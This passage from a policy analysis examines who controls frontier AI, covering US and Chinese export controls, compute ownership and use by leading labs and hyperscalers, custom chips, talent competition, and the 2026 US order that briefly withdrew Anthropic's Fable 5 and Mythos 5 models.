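The Biden administration's last major step, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was much broader. Usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have sorted every country into tiers for chip licences and controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

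That left exporters unsure which of the older requirements still applied. The Bureau took until 31 May 2026 to confirm that the 2023 rule on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries was still in force, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explained. In September 2025 it had also extended its rules to companies owned by firms on its blacklists, but six weeks later it suspended that change until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

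In January 2026 the administration relaxed the controls on chips themselves. Until then the Bureau had presumed that it would deny any application to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a case-by-case review for chips that fall below two limits. One is on memory bandwidth, at 6,500 gigabytes a second. The other is on "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

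1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

comfortably under the limit of 21,000. The rule came with conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that nobody on a US blacklist can use the chips remotely.

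If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have applied to sell up to 500,000 in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 100 extra applications a year.

Ten months later the administration tightened the controls again, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Spreading a customer's work over several linked sites does not avoid the limit, and operators already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

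The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster does not list the January policy on the H200 among the changes. A Chinese company can therefore get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, while its application for a site in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial.

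Politics had a lot to do with the rule's timing. The administration issued it on 16 November, after news reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling. President Trump left that day for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, and the Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that he often makes threats over technology before such meetings. A supplier planning a factory several years ahead cannot count on today's rules lasting that long.

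The export controls have coincided with an uneven distribution of chips. Since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The controls cannot explain all of that gap, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres. The figures also do not show who uses the chips, since Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

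### When customers design their own chips

Many people equate the chip bottleneck with Nvidia, whose position has become less secure. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre GPUs, the graphics chips that most developers train on, at more than 90%. But that figure was already a few years old, and it excluded Google's TPUs, which are not GPUs.

Google used to keep most of its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers. According to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, in 2025 it began selling whole systems to other companies, including Anthropic, which wanted at least a million chips. SemiAnalysis argued that TPUs are so cheap to run for their performance that a customer benefits even before using any, presumably because having a credible alternative helps it bargain with Nvidia. OpenAI has also designed a chip with Broadcom. Meta and Microsoft have their own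 designs, but Epoch AI says they produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up roughly 65% from the quarter before. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because more of them were newer models. By comparison, Nvidia took about three years to ship 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips.

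The market has been growing by about 26% a quarter. If it grew at that rate again, the TPU's share of new compute rose by about 60% in three months. One quarter's figures can be misleading, especially when a new generation of chips is starting to ship, but Nvidia clearly has a serious competitor.

This weakens the case for Nvidia's control much more than the case for a chip bottleneck. The designers compete for mostly the same supplies. Epoch AI tracks how much of the world's advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging goes into chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and all four use these inputs. If Google orders more TPUs while TSMC is at full capacity, TSMC has to make fewer other chips to supply them. More designers may even increase TSMC's bargaining power, since more customers compete for its capacity.

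Washington's power to deny chips has not shrunk either. The four designers are all American, and the export rules set limits by performance, regardless of brand. The January rule names AMD's MI325X alongside Nvidia's H200.

Custom chips change who holds commercial power. A developer that can choose between Nvidia and Google no longer has to accept Nvidia's price. But the companies best placed to design an alternative already own enormous data centres, so some of the power Nvidia loses goes to Google and Amazon.

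## The case that a few developers and cloud companies decide

Google designs AI chips, owns more computing power than any other company and rents some of it out. It also builds its own frontier models, which it can offer to everyone who uses its search engine. People who think large developers and cloud companies control frontier AI believe that combining such advantages matters more than having any one of them. They argue that whoever combines compute, researchers, data, revenue and users decides which models get built and when everyone else gets access to them.

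*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a lot, but serving one more customer costs little. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and 10 cents to run for each task. A company that sells a billion tasks must charge $1.10 per task to cover its costs, while one that sells ten billion needs to charge only 20 cents.

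The leading companies can also hire scarce engineers and book scarce chips before newcomers arrive, learn from their users' conversations, and charge less than their costs to keep competitors out. Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition behind the frontier, where chips and engineers are easier to find. In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) examined the risk that the market will "tip" towards one company, and warned that concentration could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power.

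Part of this argument has weakened since 2023. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, including training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Serving customers is therefore a large cost that grows with their number. No company has a monopoly at the frontier either, and Korinek himself called the competition there "incredibly dynamic" in a late 2024 piece for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Revenue is more concentrated. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

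Other supporters of this view put more weight on the owners of data centres. In *The AI Data Center Race and Big Tech Monopoly Power*, Mitchell and Farrell (2026) describe the construction boom as a speculative race in which Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are trying to control AI and extend their monopolies. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group critical of large technology companies, similarly found in a working draft on the data-centre industry that the boom was strengthening already powerful companies, including private equity firms and electric utilities as well as the technology companies.

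In 2025 the AI Now Institute argued that cloud companies would gain however the technology developed. They control the supply of compute if it stays scarce, and if models become more efficient, they can serve them more cheaply and attract more customers with lower prices. But the institute went too far in comparing them to a casino that always wins. Hyperscalers now spend most of their operating profits on building data centres, and they would be left with expensive, underused buildings if demand fell short. So far demand has grown much faster than the institute expected. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

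### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). An earlier Epoch AI estimate put their combined share at about two-thirds, up from around 60%. The exact share is uncertain, but it rose in both estimates.

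Epoch AI starts with the number of chips sold and divides them among owners using Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and companies' spending on data centres. It counts Google as the owner of every TPU and Amazon as the owner of every Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. It plans to revisit this rule because Broadcom intends to sell TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic.

Because developers rent so much of their compute, ownership figures do not show who uses it. OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of it between them. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for each of the five, with ranges that it thinks have a 90% chance of including the true figure:

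| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's figures for its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo on Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
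| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's statements and satellite images |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the firmer ones because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this into computing power. Including servers and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt can run about 690 of them. A newer Nvidia GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the H100's peak rate, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of old and new chips matches Nvidia's sales, which gives a total of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. It checked this with a second estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got 1.64 million.

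The estimate for Google DeepMind involves more guesswork. Epoch AI thinks that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, and Google has said that about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million.

Neither percentage comes from Google. Meta does not disclose its lab's share of compute either, and Epoch AI calls its own method for estimating it "vibe-sy". The main source for Anthropic is a competitor's memo to investors, which put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. However, Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Rapid growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the difference.

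The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, as Epoch AI assumes in its main scenario, about 16 million were running worldwide, and the five developers used 38% of them. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the developers' share rises to 51%. But a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, because Epoch AI derives them from chips sold. The true share is probably under half, but it could be slightly over.

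Owning compute and using it give companies different kinds of power. The owner chooses which customers get its next data centre and at what price, while the customer decides what to train. The owner can't easily take capacity back, because cloud contracts for AI often last about five years.

### What happens if the leading labs keep growing faster

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead by supposing that the two companies have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share after *t* years is then

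20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t.

It doubles when (4 ÷ 3)^t = 2, which takes

ln 2 ÷ ln (4 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.4 years.

After five years it reaches about 84% (20% × 4.21). It would pass 100% after about 5.6 years, so at least one of the growth rates has to change before then.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies' actual share was 15 to 20% at the end of 2025, and if it started at 15%, it would reach 63% after five years. The result is even more sensitive to the difference between the growth rates. If the companies' compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would take 4.5 years to double.

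The fourfold rate comes from only two years of OpenAI's history, 2024 and 2025, when the company tripled its power capacity each year and newer chips got more computing out of each watt. Its internal forecast for 2027 suggests that power capacity will grow more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year. Spending in 2026 has kept up with the illustration so far. In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic's compute bill reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters, to about $6 billion.

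OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to find the capacity, and other customers have booked much of the world's compute under long contracts. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. If the two companies come to use most of the world's compute, their own compute can then grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth from that point would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

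All of this spending depends on customers who are free to leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public shows cloud contracts committing it to billions of dollars of spending. Those commitments would put heavy pressure on its margins if demand slowed. A lab in that position might have to give up capacity just when a richer competitor could afford to take it.

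### Competition for researchers

A newcomer can buy chips more easily than it can hire people who know how to train a frontier model. Vipra and Korinek pointed out that training such people takes years, so higher pay does little to increase their number in the short run. A newcomer has to hire them from the leading companies, usually for more money, because few people want to move to a company that is behind. Vipra and Korinek also cited a count of papers at NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference. Google and DeepMind together contributed the most papers in 2019, with Stanford University a distant second. That count predates ChatGPT, and companies now keep more of their best work secret, so papers are a poor guide to where the leading researchers work today.

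In 2025 Meta spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Meta's own chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire and promised them "by far the greatest compute per researcher", according to Epoch AI. A company with a lot of compute can therefore attract people who would have fewer chips elsewhere.

Meta's hiring campaign put it back among the serious competitors, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as trying to catch up. Microsoft and SpaceX have also brought in people from smaller companies. Microsoft put Mustafa Suleyman, who had run the start-up Inflection, in charge of its AI division. SpaceX bought the coding-software company Cursor in 2026 and set its staff to work on models with SpaceXAI.

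Researchers who leave the leading developers also take knowledge with them. Google's engineers invented the transformer, the design behind most large language models, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a successful product. Mira Murati left OpenAI before starting Thinking Machines. Moves like these make it hard for one company to keep a method to itself, though those who leave still need funding for their experiments. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025. About $8 billion of that went on compute, and the other $11 billion, which includes staff, is more than most start-ups could ever raise.

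### Unreleased models and AI-assisted research

A closed developer can use a model before anyone else knows it exists. Its researchers can finish the next model sooner by having the new one write code, run experiments and look for mistakes. Competitors get the same help only when the developer releases the model or they build one as good. They also can't distil the model before they can see its answers. If the developer uses each new model for several months before releasing it, comparing public models will make its lead look smaller than it is.

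In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend cannot last long. This figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. But if agents let each researcher test more ideas, researchers will need more compute for the tests, and the labs with the most compute will gain the most.

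Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that models able to improve themselves even slightly would make technical progress fast and continuous. Being first would then be worth less on its own, and a leader could stay ahead only by investing even more in research, production and marketing. On their account, AI-assisted research would favour the richest companies, though not necessarily the current leader.

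Developers can also give selected customers a head start. OpenAI let a few partners build products with GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. One was the payments company Stripe, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. Google had long published its AI papers freely, but after ChatGPT appeared it began holding them back until it had turned the work into products.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but decided not to release it to the public. It published an account of new software vulnerabilities the model had found. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that the account left out details needed to check it, and that the limited release kept independent experts from testing the model. She later called the announcement "a marketing post". Outsiders therefore had to rely largely on Anthropic's word for how far ahead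 Mythos was, and a company that keeps a model private can exaggerate its lead as well as hide it.

A developer that keeps a model private earns less from it while still paying for the compute, and a competitor may release something similar first. A company with large cloud bills can't afford to keep many of its best models to itself for long.

### Developers and clouds depend on each other

Some of the cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic also invest in them and compete with them. Fortune (2026) expected Google and Amazon, both early investors, to be among the biggest winners when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Google therefore profits from Anthropic's success even when that success hurts Google's own models, but DeepMind can't use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic.

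When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic pays for the compute and reportedly gives the cloud company about half of its gross margin on the sale. These payments came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic therefore made most of its sales outside the cloud companies' own services, though it still used their chips.

Cloud companies also depend on developers. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Epoch AI calculates that if Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 58% of those chips. If Anthropic left, Amazon would need new customers for many chips that few other companies have written software for. CoreWeave depends on its customers even more. One of them, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 45% of its revenue in the first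 quarter of 2026.

OpenAI has become less tied to a single cloud. Microsoft was once its exclusive provider, and in 2025 was still entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to the AI Now Institute. OpenAI now has contracts with several other providers, including Google and Amazon, and Amazon's cloud also sells access to OpenAI's models. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement, and OpenAI gave up its share of what Microsoft earns from hosting OpenAI's models. A developer with several suppliers can bargain with them, but most of the alternatives are still hyperscalers.

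In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent data-centre capacity from SpaceX, a direct competitor. The deal covered all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its cloud computing in 2025. Even after handing over Colossus 1, SpaceX had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year, and its own lab, SpaceXAI, could use most of them. SpaceX evidently preferred the rent to keeping every chip away from a rival.

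SpaceX has since signed two more such deals. Google, which owns more compute than anyone else, agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. The start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month for less compute. A new developer can therefore get compute without a hyperscaler's permission, but even Reflection's contract costs $1.8 billion a year.

### Compute outside the leading labs

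In Epoch AI's main scenario, organizations other than the five leading labs had about 10 million of the world's 16 million operating H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks that smaller language-model developers and companies serving open-weight models use some of this compute, and that the rest goes to image generation, biology, robotics and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. The leading labs are therefore far from controlling all the compute others could use to build or run AI.

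This argument works better against the power of the labs than against the power of the cloud companies. If hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute and the five labs use 38%, hyperscalers must own at least 33% that the labs don't use, which is more than half of the remaining 62%. The estimate is rough because the ownership figures count chips sold while the usage figures count chips in operation. Still, most of the apparently spare compute belongs to the same few companies, and much of it is already used profitably. Meta's recommendation systems, for example, support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year.

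The company with the most chips does not necessarily have the best models. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding agents, which accounted for much of the year's growth in demand, even though Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

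## The case that governments have the final say

Even a company with the best chips and the best model has to switch the model off if its government tells it to. People who think governments control frontier AI accept that companies build it, but argue that companies keep control of it only as far as the states with authority over them allow. A developer's staff, servers and bank accounts are all in some country, and officials there can forbid it to serve certain customers, block its sale to a foreign buyer, or require a licence before it exports its technology.

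Until 2026, the evidence for this view came mostly from export controls on chips. That year, the United States used export control law against a finished model, and China proposed export licences for its most advanced models.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and it gave officials until 1 August to write a testing framework (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, 2026).

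Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much harder line with Anthropic. In a letter on 12 June, it ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5, which was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which was for cybersecurity professionals. The order applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

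Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the danger was. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic described it as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix the flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

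*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and a different one from David Sacks, a former White House AI official. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. He compared what the jailbreak unlocked to a working cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it chips. The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right.

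Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that officials should be able to block a model if independent tests found it unacceptably dangerous. The company complained that the order followed no transparent process and rested on weak technical evidence. Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But Graylin and Rosenwasser reported that the administration soon extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well.

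Fable 5 came back with new safeguards on 1 July, 19 days after the order. A week later, Mythos 5 was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

A single letter had therefore taken a leading model off the market worldwide in one evening, without a vote in Congress or a court order. Keeping it off the market would have been harder. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the entire American AI industry, which gave the administration a reason to settle quickly.

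On 4 August the White House showed the leading developers its testing framework. The framework asks them to submit closed American models before release if the models show state-of-the-art skill in cybersecurity and hacking, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review leaves out US open-weight models"), which drew on American press reports. American open-weight models are exempt, at least until one makes a breakthrough. The White House did not plan to publish the text, and developers may disagree with officials about what counts as state of the art. Submission is voluntary, but some people in the industry thought it risky to release a model without submitting it first, which is understandable after what happened to Fable 5.

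The exemption came eleven days after Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies published their open letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the letter helped. An essay in Tech Policy Press also called banning open models a terrible idea, but argued that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A practical objection to the exemption is that testing before release matters more for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the government can order its developer to withdraw it, as it did in June.

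### The dispute over whether access is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send these letters without consulting the public, and it had used them before to block chip sales to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the letter's legal basis odd because the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the letter to every foreign national. The department also did not explain in the letter what military-intelligence use the models had.

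More basically, the government also has to show that a foreign user's exchange with a model includes something that counts as an export. When somebody in Paris sends Claude a question, the weights stay on a server and only an answer goes to France.

Rozenshtein considered three things that could count as the export. The weights are the clearest fit because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. The model's answers might also count, since export law covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. But that theory would justify shutting out every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The broadest theory is that access to the running model is itself an export, whatever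 the user asks.

The theory about access draws on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the release legally counts as an export to that person's home country. But the rule covers only actual releases, and in 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that potential access to technology is not a release. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

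The government's best reply is probably that access might eventually give away much of what export controls protect, if a foreign developer can train its own model on Claude's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review answered with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code, the version of a program a computer runs, to the source code a programmer wrote, but the deemed export rules cover source code and not object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers a controlled release when the possibility of laboriously reconstructing source code does not make object code one.

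The legal basis for the June order is disputed. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein took this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use, although he considered the order at least plausible. Harvard Law Review was more doubtful and called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, eight days before Fable 5 returned. After the department had begun to ease the controls, Tech Policy Press still described their application to hosted models as unsettled.

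The order would have affected fewer engineers than some critics claimed. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad, and concluded that the order locked most of these companies' engineers out of their own models. But the legal definition of a foreign national excludes American citizens and lawful permanent residents, wherever they were born. Still, the order might have shut out people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

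Fable 5 went offline despite these legal doubts. Anthropic complied and argued afterwards, as most companies would when a government cites national security. A court might later limit the government's power, but by then a model could have lost much of its lead.

### China's talks with developers and its draft catalogue

The Chinese government already had more formal control over its developers. They must pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public, and companies had registered more than 700 by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

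Beijing can also stop a company from leaving. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced it would remain independent. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No more running: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), calls the affair a major reason for the export rules that followed.

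In June and early July, China's Ministry of Commerce led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The talks covered both closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials also raised the possibility of restricting who may fund AI start-ups and of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Two of the people said Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos, which they feared Washington might use to attack Chinese software.

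The draft that China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published on 16 October was milder. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. A ban rules out the export altogether, while a restriction means that the exporter needs a licence. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* ("Commerce ministry explains revision of the export catalogue"), reported how the ministry expects to treat different cases. Together with Rong's account, that gives the following picture for AI:

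| Treatment | Main cases |
|---|---|
| Banned | Models trained on China's "core data"; powerful agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work; AI that writes and mutates malicious code |
| Restricted | Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category; models above certain limits on size or ability; advanced agents; AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities |
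| Restricted, with automatic licences | Releasing restricted technology as open source; using it in data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad; joint research abroad |
| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open source or academic papers; access through apps, websites or an API, the channel through which other programs use a hosted model |

The draft restricts a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests: it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, it has at least 2 trillion weights, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The test of size is probably easier to meet than the test of compute. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a model like it would reach the compute limit after

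10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens,

about 30 times as much text as Ai2 used for Olmicro 2.7B.

Rong lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion weights: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller, at 1.6 trillion, but ranks in the top ten. The draft would make little difference to K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, because their weights are already public and therefore exempt. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it would not be exempt. A bank in Brazil could use it over the internet without a licence, but Baidu would need one to install it on the bank's own servers.

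The ministry said it had consulted major companies before publishing the draft, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of its spokesperson's answers. That may help explain why the draft protects the two main ways in which Chinese developers reach foreign customers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gave further reasons for Beijing to hold back. Open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world, help start-ups find investors and staff, put pressure on expensive American competitors, and let developers with few chips rely on others to run their models. Webster had no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and thought it might do so if a model's hacking capabilities began to threaten China itself.

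A temporary registration system took effect on 16 October, while the final rules were still pending. Exporters now have to tell the Ministry of Commerce before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad, or before a foreign owner takes control of one. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so the draft had not stopped open releases near the frontier. The consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, which would leave the registration system in force.

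### More power before release than after it

American export law has an exemption much like China's. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations excludes software that its owner has published widely. Harvard Law Review traces the American exemption to the constitutional protection of free expression, while the Chinese ministry justifies its version as support for open source and international exchange. Both exemptions also reflect a practical limit. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that nobody can recall published weights.

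Both governments therefore have most of their power before a model's weights become public. That period ends on the day of release for an open-weight model, but a developer can keep a model closed for as long as it likes, and the government can step in at any time while it does, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

China's draft uses that period in a way American rules do not. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans export of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power") reports that past open releases are exempt and that future ones would get automatic licences. The ministry says approval would come almost as soon as a company files. But the company would still have to file, so officials would learn about a release in time to object. They could later stop granting licences automatically without designing a new system.

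The United States has no such step for open weights. Its August framework leaves them out, and even the Biden administration's abandoned rule on model weights covered only closed models. A developer that has not yet posted its weights may not be able to rely on the exemption for published software, so a letter like the one Anthropic received might still arrive in time if officials knew the release was coming.

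### Whether denial drives users away

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that using this power defeats its purpose, because customers who lose access to one country's models will turn to another's. On 13 June, the day after the order to Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a standard free licence and advertised that users anywhere could download and run it. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana then promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls.

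Graylin and Rosenwasser present all three announcements as responses to the order. The marketing may well have been, but large models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready. The order at most affected when and how the company released it. The announcements are good evidence that competitors saw an opportunity, but they don't show how many customers moved.

Their evidence on use has a similar weakness. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. But most of that period came before the order, and it is unusually easy for OpenRouter's customers to switch models.

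Some customers probably tried other models in June. But Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's models still worked, so a business that needed a replacement quickly did not have to choose a Chinese one. Nineteen days is too short for most large organisations to change suppliers. Better evidence of lasting switching would be customers who left in June and stayed away after Fable 5 returned, or governments that changed their purchasing rules because of the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser offer neither. They mention that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Qwen, but do not show that the order influenced either choice.

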